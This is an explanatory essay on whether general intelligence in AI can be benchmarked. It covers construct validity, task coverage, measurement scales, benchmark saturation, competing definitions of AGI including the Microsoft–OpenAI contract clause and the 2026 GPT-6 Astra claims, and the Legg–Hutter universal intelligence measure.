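# Can general intelligence in AI be benchmarked? Thresholds, limits and the gaps in test coverage

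## What it would take to measure general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. There is no generally accepted test for AGI.

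General intelligence is hard to measure, first of all because people define it differently. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago and still falls short of others. One reason is that breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) and level (how well it does them) vary separately. A pocket calculator beats any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict text, like those behind chatbots) wrote clumsily but would attempt almost any request. People who care mostly about breadth can therefore judge the same system very differently from people who care mostly about level.

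### From tasks to a score to a claim

Researchers usually measure and compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and describes each by the phenomenon its designers want to measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that turns answers into a number, and the claim that someone then makes from the result. Its worked example is GSM8K, an older and widely used test. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it equals the stored one.

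A model that scores 90% on a benchmark got nine in ten of the benchmark's problems right. Any conclusion beyond that is an inference, and a claim about general intelligence requires two.

One inference is from a model's score to its ability. GSM8K problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model could reason well and still lose marks by multiplying badly. The designers gave their own model a calculator for this reason. A model could also gain marks without reasoning if the problems or close copies of them had appeared in its training text. Scores fell significantly when researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues consider a likely sign that this had happened. They still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but are less comfortable with treating the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

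The other inference is from the ability to general intelligence. Suppose a system has shown real ability in law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that this record fits narrower hypotheses as well as it fits the hypothesis of a general ability. The system may, for example, do well only when a problem is short, complete and in a familiar format. This hypothesis and the general one predict the same results on every task in the battery and differ only on tasks outside it. Changing the format, or making the problems long and incomplete, would help to choose between them, but adding a fifth subject in the same style would not.

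Good evidence for each inference taken singly is also not enough. Reynolds writes this as a principle:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two steps of an argument, Warr(C) means that the evidence for a step is good enough for the use at hand, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined argument that takes C₁ and then C₂. The combination can fail because the two steps use the same word for different things. One study might show "mathematical ability" on tidy school problems, and another might show that "mathematical ability" among working engineers is associated with broad competence. Both could be right without showing that the school problems measure the same ability the engineers have.

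*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a 2025 paper, splits an argument from a test score into sub-inferences, each with its own conditions, and finds that broader conclusions rest on more of them. A claim of general intelligence is about as broad as a conclusion from a test can be. Such a claim would be stronger if scores on very different tests rose and fell together, a pattern that statisticians summarise as a general factor, but that too would be evidence about the tests in the sample.

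### What can go wrong between a test and its meaning

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A written exam on road signs has high construct validity as a test of knowledge of road signs but low construct validity as a test of driving. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure reasoning directly, as one can measure height. Researchers can instead check whether several tests of the supposed ability agree with one another, and whether they agree less with tests of something else. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. Where the articles defined the phenomenon they were testing, nearly half of the definitions were contested.

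Coverage is the share of the tasks within a claim's scope that the tests sample. A history exam with questions on three of a book's twelve chapters covers a quarter of the book, and a student who gets full marks may know nothing about the other nine chapters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats coverage as a question of whether an evaluation tests the full scope of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure. In AI, the gaps do seem to be in abilities that are harder to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, finds useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking). A deeper problem is that general intelligence has no universally accepted list of what it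 includes, so we can't work out a test's coverage of it the way we can work out the exam's from the book's table of contents.

Even with an agreed list of tasks, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. A task distribution is a set of tasks together with the frequency or weight of each. Suppose a cook gets 90% of fried dishes right and 20% of baked ones. In a diner where four in five orders are for fried food, the cook succeeds 76% of the time. In a bakery with the proportions reversed, the same cook succeeds 34% of the time. Benchmarks have a task distribution even if nobody chose it. Bean and colleagues use the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters pick numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's results on AIME don't predict how well it will handle large, awkward ones. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review drew any of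 their tasks at random from a stated range.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that sets its memory, tools and interface during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that a system must work out without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society. It is unclear which figure should count as the model's score. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, tools included, because developers often don't disclose the parts and outsiders can't easily separate them. They acknowledge that this seems to imply that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

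A human baseline is the set of scores that a stated group of people achieved on the same tasks. "Human-level" therefore has no clear meaning until one knows which humans were tested. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. This is a reasonable choice, but a system could score above that group's median in every subject and still be worse than a professional in each. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 32.4% of the articles made any comparison with people.

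### What kind of number a score is

Even if all of this went well, another difficulty would remain, because numbers can carry different amounts of information. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales into the four levels that most people still use. The simplest level only labels categories, but the other three matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only order. An exam ranking, for example, shows who came first and second, but not whether the gap between them was one mark or thirty. An interval scale also has equal steps, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Comparing temperatures as ratios requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, such as kelvin. 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are about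 293 and 283 kelvin, so the warmer temperature is less than 4% hotter.

Benchmark scores, like exam marks, can be read on two scales. As a count of correct answers they form a ratio scale, so 80 is twice 40. As a measure of how well a student knows the subject, exam marks are probably only ordinal, so equal gains in marks may not reflect equal gains in knowledge. Getting from 40 to 50 might take a weekend with the formula sheet, while getting from 90 to 100 might take a year. Averaging benchmark scores across subjects makes the problem worse. Reynolds notes that putting law and mathematics on a common scale from zero to one doesn't make a gain of 0.05 the same amount of improvement in both.

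The kind of scale a test needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. A scale that only ranks systems is enough to show that one system is better than another, or that it lies above some threshold. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that AI is halfway from some earlier model to human level, require a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Claims that one system is "twice as capable" as another also require a true zero, meaning a score that represents no capability at all.

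### Three meanings of "asymptotic"

Some people speak of general intelligence as something AI approaches but never quite reaches. The term for this is "asymptotic", which in mathematics describes a curve whose distance from a line shrinks towards zero. Applied to AI, the term has at least three meanings, which are easy to confuse.

General intelligence could be defined as a limit, such as the weighted average of a system's scores on an endless list of tasks, where the weights add up to 1 and each score lies between 0 and 1. No test can cover the whole list. If the tested tasks carry 60% of the weight and a system does all of them perfectly, its true value lies between 0.6 and 1. Testing more tasks narrows that range, so the tester's estimate can converge even if the system doesn't change.

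A graph of scores over time that rises steeply and then flattens just under 100% can show saturation, the point at which top systems score so near a test's ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated R by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error (roughly, how far chance alone would move it). Its saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the paper counts as high.

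The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how the noise in scores is estimated. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. To keep very long tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise using the square root of the number of questions, about 32, which gives an index of about 0.93. Using the full 1,000 would give about 0.09. When they checked how much this choice matters, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of the index, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

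The index can also be high when the leading models bunch together at a low score, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, which they say is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Sometimes faulty marking holds scores down. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing had tests that rejected working solutions.

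When benchmark scores level off, the cause is the limit of the test unless there is evidence otherwise, just as a thermometer whose scale stops at 50 degrees will read 50 in any oven. If the test is valid, a score near the ceiling can mean that models have mastered that task, but it doesn't mean that their abilities have stopped growing.

Finally, "asymptotic" can mean that intelligence itself has an upper bound for any possible system. Flat benchmark curves are not evidence of such a bound, because each benchmark's scoring rule sets its maximum score. There is also no good reason to put the bound at the human level. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who established AGI as a field, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

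### The term AGI, and four views of what there is to measure

According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who didn't know of that paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book that Goertzel was preparing. Legg co-wrote the DeepMind paper, so this part of the account is first-hand. The book described AGI differently, emphasizing self-understanding, autonomy and learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was made. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century but cites no early use, and the term is probably newer than that, although the ambition does go back that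 far.

Gubrud's wording suggests a comparison with people, while the book's suggests a test on new problems. Later writers differ more widely, and their views fall roughly into four groups. The threshold view is that general intelligence is a line a system has or has not crossed, so the natural test is pass-or-fail. The limit view is that it is a quantity over unboundedly many tasks, so finite tests can only approximate it. The profile view is that it is a set of separate abilities with no single true total, so testers should report strengths and weaknesses one by one. The relative view is that a claim of generality has no meaning until somebody specifies a set of tasks, their weights and a resource budget.

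## The view that general intelligence is a line to be crossed

Some abilities are all-or-nothing. A computer is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it could carry out any calculation that any other computer can. A calculator that only adds and multiplies isn't Turing-complete, and making it faster wouldn't change that. It would become Turing-complete if it could also store results and use them to choose its next step.

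Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. If that is right, the threshold is a real feature of minds, and people who disagree about where it lies are disagreeing about a fact.

### Why generality might be binary

Ruthenis starts from what people can do. A chess player thinks in strategies instead of holding every sequence of moves in mind, and an economist thinks about a market instead of a million traders. People learn to reason about both markets and single traders, though the two follow very different rules. Some systems are too big for anyone's working memory, but pen and paper help, so Ruthenis treats this limit as one of quantity, not kind.

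Ruthenis draws the line at the ability to add new concepts, because a system with a fixed stock, however large, will eventually meet a situation that none of its concepts fits. Any mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to work with compressed descriptions, and it can't know in advance which ones it will need. Chemistry, biology and geopolitics, for example, each require new concepts.

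The essay places the language models of 2023 below the line. It gives the example of a made-up variable, "vulpnftj", with the value −1. A model asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis argues that the model has a template for arithmetic with a blank for the variable's name, and that it fills in such blanks but never makes a new template. On this account, its more impressive feats use more abstract templates, up to something like "do mathematical reasoning".

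This is harder to believe of current models. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article from 虎嗅网 on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model invented its own notation in unfamiliar environments and worked there more efficiently than the median person, but discarded the notation after use and couldn't build on it in later tasks. One could describe inventing the notation as the ability Ruthenis thought was missing, or as filling in a blank at a higher level. It is unclear what observation would decide between these descriptions.

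Ruthenis accepts much of this difficulty. A newly formed general ability might at first control so little of a system's behaviour that the system would act almost exactly like one without it. Similarly, humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size. An obvious test would be to train a system only on what people knew up to some year and see whether it could make later discoveries. In the discussion that followed the essay, Ruthenis objected that over a short interval a system might succeed by combining ideas already in its training data, while over a long one, such as 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too. An interval in between might work, but nobody knows how to find it, so the argument still lacks a usable test for whether a system has crossed the line.

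A critic in the same discussion granted that universality is binary but expected the properties underlying it, such as the complexity of the rules a system has learned, to grow smoothly. Ruthenis answered that a system able to build new concepts on top of its own can improve without outside feedback, so crossing the line would change the pace of all later progress. The critic pointed out that AI research already has similar loops, because better AI helps researchers build better AI, and saw no reason to expect the new loop to be much more powerful.

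The comparison with computers supports the critic's view. Turing-completeness is a low bar, as Ruthenis says, and the computers of the 1950s met it, apart from their finite memory. Crossing that line made all later software possible in principle, but people still had to spend decades writing it and building faster machines. Similarly, an AI system could be general in Ruthenis's sense and still be bad at nearly everything.

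### A line for contracts and courts

A threshold can be useful in practice even if general intelligence increases smoothly. Laws often draw sharp lines across smooth quantities. Many countries set the voting age at 18, for example, although political judgement develops gradually. AI companies' safety policies include danger thresholds because someone has to decide whether to release a model. Similarly, if a contract ends certain payments once AGI exists, the parties need a yes-or-no answer on a particular day, which a list of test scores doesn't provide.

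Microsoft and OpenAI tried for almost seven years to treat AGI as a line to be crossed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the attempt through OpenAI's web pages. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The contract became public during a later court case, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

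To meet this definition, a system would have to do better than people at more than half of economically valuable work. That half could be counted in jobs, hours or wages, and a system that replaced a few highly paid professions might meet the definition by wages but not by jobs. The definition also doesn't specify whether plumbing and nursing count, which humans the system has to beat, or whether being much cheaper but slightly worse counts as outperforming them. Work that machines do almost for free may also lose most of its market value, so a system could shrink its own share of valuable work by doing that work well.

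Small differences in wording also change what would meet the definition. OpenAI's charter, the public statement of its mission, uses the word "systems", while the contract has "a system". Under the charter, one model could write the software and another could drive the trucks. Fortune's (2025) restatement of the public definition is easier to meet in two ways, because it limits the work to "cognitive tasks" and requires the system only to match a human.

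At one point the companies used a financial threshold instead. According to a report in The Information that Willison recounts, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could check actual profits, but "able to generate" refers to potential profits, which are open to dispute. Profit is also a poor measure of generality, because a narrow product could earn $100 billion if it were popular enough, while a general system that its owner gave away would earn nothing.

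Someone also has to decide whether a system meets the chosen definition. OpenAI originally had this power alone, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would now run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify a test for them to use.

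In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed. Both were gone two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on April 27. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. In September, when a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, as 虎嗅网 reported.

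This is fairly strong evidence against the practical argument, at least for contracts. Both companies had billions of dollars at stake and good reason to want a clear answer, and they ended up choosing calendar dates and a cap. They needed a line, but it didn't have to be based on general intelligence.

Amazon may have made a different choice. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI would depend on an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. The filings that GeekWire examined contain a milestone that would require Amazon to pay within five business days, but Amazon redacted the milestone's definition. According to Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the reported trigger, so the milestone may not concern AGI.

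Courts have come close to having to decide whether an AI system has reached AGI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that its GPT-4 model had already done so, as Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* recounts. Siegler observed that a jury would in effect have to define the term at trial. When Musk's dispute with OpenAI reached a jury in 2026, the claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Jurors found that he had waited too long to bring them, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), so the verdict didn't depend on what AGI is.

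### Tests with a pass mark

The practical argument might work with a better test. The oldest candidate is the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart.

It is debatable what counts as "reliably" fooling a judge. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, but he didn't set this as a pass mark. A judge who has an hour and knows the typical mistakes of chatbots is much harder to fool. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed a version of the test in 2025 and that this barely made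 the news. One good reason for the lack of interest is that the test measures whether a machine seems human, so a very capable machine could fail by doing long division faster than a person can.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The test doesn't specify how many homes the machine must manage, how long it may take or whether it may ask where the filters are. A robot built only for kitchens might pass, while a person in a wheelchair might be stopped by the front steps and a model with no body can't take the test.

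The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures their progress. The test is therefore mostly a gradual measure, with a pass only at the top of the scale. The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. According to 虎嗅网, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only about 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%. The same article describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI that fell behind on rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Whether the AI could do the job is debatable, because many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months.

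Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies' claims, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet at the end of 2024 about ten tasks. AGI Society reports that they treated success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three much more ambitious tasks are writing books of Pulitzer calibre, writing screenplays of Oscar calibre and making scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre. Reaching eight requires success on at least one of these three. Almost every human would fail, and people would disagree about which borderline attempts met the standard.

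Even the plainer tasks leave room for argument. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. But according to AGI Society, OpenAI had by then used Astra to formalise and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. That is very close to the task on proofs. Marcus could fairly reply that one proof, however hard, doesn't show that a system can translate arbitrary proofs, but someone would then have to decide how many proofs are enough.

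### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with a briefing that Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI but left them to decide for themselves. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results instead of using the term.

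Huang made the claim without qualification, and in his September 6 post he added that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). TechSpot (2026) remarked that he had made the same declaration before and seemed to be trying to sell more chips. His interest is a good reason not to take his word for it, though it isn't evidence for or against the claim.

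AGI Society responded by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. AGI Society notes that Astra has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Much of the evidence for or against the announcement is therefore missing.

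The existing results vary a lot. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these benchmarks has an agreed score at which AGI begins. AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it, so the discovery can't count as Astra's.

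虎嗅网 goes further and argues that the dispute itself shows AGI hasn't arrived, because people would have stopped arguing if a model had really crossed the line. This doesn't follow, since two people can agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI if they mean different things by the term. Their disagreement would be evidence of how they use the word, and it could last however capable models became.

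### Moving the goalposts

People who think that AI has crossed the line often say that sceptics keep moving it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people start to see it as a mechanical skill. The standard example is chess, which was a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then mattered much less. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, reports the view of a friend of the writer that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

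The charge is partly fair, but dropping a test after a machine passes it can also be right. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common question types, such as number sequences with a gap, and could do nothing else. It would have been silly to call the program intelligent just to avoid moving the goalposts. The tests had been built for people, in whom skill at number sequences tends to go with other abilities, and the program showed that the same didn't hold for machines.

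Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the charge against Marcus. He had helped develop a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult and then, Forrester says, shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet. But the bet is from the end of 2024 and the definition is from October 2025, so he didn't invent harder tasks after seeing what Astra could do, though he did choose which of his two standards to bring up. Forrester has a stronger case that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, than of AGI.

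Publishing a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did, removes much of the temptation to change the standard later, but people can still interpret a vague word like "calibre" more loosely or more strictly once the results are in. A company that wants to announce AGI can also lower the standard by choosing the easiest definition in circulation, or it can give no definition.

### Whether the line is already behind us

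Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model that can do it can be asked for an open-ended range of things. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, and some patients with brain damage lose it but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such clean separation.

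This position is consistent and makes the line fairly easy to locate, but crossing it implies little about how well a system does anything. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should learn better than people while reading far less than they do, instead of needing the whole internet. His objection concerns efficiency, so Agüera y Arcas could accept it and still call the models general.

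Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees that ChatGPT was meaningfully general when it appeared in 2022, but she concludes that "AGI" may have stopped being a useful term then. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud. When no system came near any of the definitions, the cloud was far away, and pointing at it gave a good enough direction. AI abilities have turned out to be very uneven, and current systems are now somewhere inside the cloud, so pointing at it no longer helps. She suggests that people who expect a sudden change name the milestone they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a person.

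Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, argued in January 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 didn't meet OpenAI's definition. One of her reasons was that it couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine. But she doesn't find the argument very interesting, and she proposes a self-sufficient AI population as the line instead. This would be a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power plants, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died.

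Cotra's line is vivid, and a good exam result would not show that AI had crossed it. Crossing it also depends on the state of the world, because even very capable systems would fall short if people still ran the power plants. Cotra counts this as an advantage, since she expects companies to automate quickly once they can. She also predicts a period when AI and robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few humans still working could be replaced. Nobody can run the test directly, so any verdict would have to be inferred from smaller tests, as it is for AGI.

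Even a carefully chosen milestone has no exact boundary, but this may not matter much. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared approaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. People disagree about where the Bay Area begins, but it is a real place, and a driver from Los Angeles can head there without deciding exactly where it begins. Similarly, the lack of an exact threshold doesn't show that AGI is meaningless.

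The comparison works less well near the destination. Any definition of the Bay Area includes the middle of San Francisco, but definitions of general intelligence can disagree widely about the same AI system. Astra was near the top of a very hard mathematics test while failing more than half of an automation test, as if one map showed the car in San Francisco and another showed it in Nevada. Further progress might bring the definitions into agreement, since a system that outperformed people at everything would satisfy nearly all of them. Until then, anyone who has promised a payment when general intelligence is reached needs to specify what counts as reaching it.

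## The view that general intelligence is a limit that finite tests approximate

The limit view sets no threshold for general intelligence, because success over an endless list of tasks is a matter of degree. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned this idea into a formula that is still influential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, places human-level AGI partway along a continuum whose endpoint is a theoretical ideal.

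### The formula, step by step

Legg and Hutter first define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a program. In each round, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and gets a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. A smart agent would change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

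The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in that environment, averaged over chance events. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. The cap prevents one environment with very large rewards from outweighing the rest. The set is infinite, and it is very broad because a computer could simulate every known law of physics.

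K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) turns complexity into a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment with a complexity of 3 bits gets a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 13 bits gets 1/8,192. The weights must shrink somehow, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and the total, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

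Legg and Hutter chose this tapering because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is open to doubt because preferring simple explanations can be a good habit even if success in simple worlds isn't worth more than success in complicated ones.

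The formula gives sensible results in clear cases. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps track of which actions have led to rewards would score higher by earning a little reward in a huge number of environments.

### The agent at the top of the scale

The weighted sum of rewards is like the reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random, with simpler environments more likely. Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent for this situation, called AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure by construction, since they derived the measure from the theory of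 AIXI.

Even AIXI scores below 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so nobody can build it. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that programs can come arbitrarily close to its score if later rewards count for less and less. A program could store AIXI's early actions in a table, and if the table were large enough, the rewards after it ran out would hardly matter. The table would be impractically large and nobody knows how to fill it in, but a real machine could still approach the top score asymptotically, without ever equaling it.

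Legg and Hutter would call such a machine highly intelligent, because they count results and ignore the computing needed to get them. Others disagree, including the AI researcher François Chollet, who later defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

### What a finite test can estimate

No program can compute the measure exactly, mainly because of K. The length of any program that reproduces an environment is an upper limit on the environment's complexity. But to show that a 100-bit program is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those keep running without producing anything. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. A tester might therefore have to raise an environment's weight years later if somebody finds a shorter program.

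Legg and Hutter don't think this is a reason to change the definition. They compare intelligence with randomness. A random sequence has no pattern, but nobody can check for every pattern, so statisticians run many tests and conclude only that a sequence looks random so far. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could design a patterned sequence that passed. Similarly, if intelligence were defined as a high score on some list of benchmarks, someone could design a system that scored high without being intelligent.

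Sampling avoids part of the problem. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated environments by picking the symbols of a program at random. Longer programs come up less often, so the sampling already applies the weights and the tester can average the scores directly. Legg and Veness ran most of their agents in 10,000 sampled environments. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average from a random sample of that size is usually within 0.01 of the true average, even though the list of environments is infinite. Few ordinary benchmarks can support such a claim, because few draw their tasks at random from a stated range.

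The estimate covers only what could have been sampled. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran too long, since these might never stop, and ended each trial after a fixed number of rounds. Sampling also tells a tester almost nothing about any particular complex task, such as chess, tax law or surgery. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, a tester could sample for the lifetime of the universe without drawing it, and being unable to play chess would not measurably lower a system's score.

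Simple environments can also dominate the result. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was bad at trivial problems would score badly. The weight was more spread out in the sample that Legg and Veness drew. Almost 40% of their programs had ten symbols or fewer, and many of those with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to the researchers. The influence of trivial problems therefore depends on the programming language and on which programs the tester throws out.

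### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a practical test for any person, animal or machine, whatever its speed or level of intelligence. They called it an anytime test because the examiner could stop it at any moment and still get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

Their design replaces K with a version that also counts running time, which a computer can calculate. It leaves out environments where the agent's actions have no effect on its rewards, since these can't be used to compare agents. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random has to average zero. In one example, a robot sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and presses one of three buttons to choose a cell. It gets two bananas (a reward of 1) for the white ball's cell, one banana (0) for the empty cell and none (−1) for the black ball's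 cell. A robot that presses buttons at random averages zero, and one that has worked out the rule earns 1 every time.

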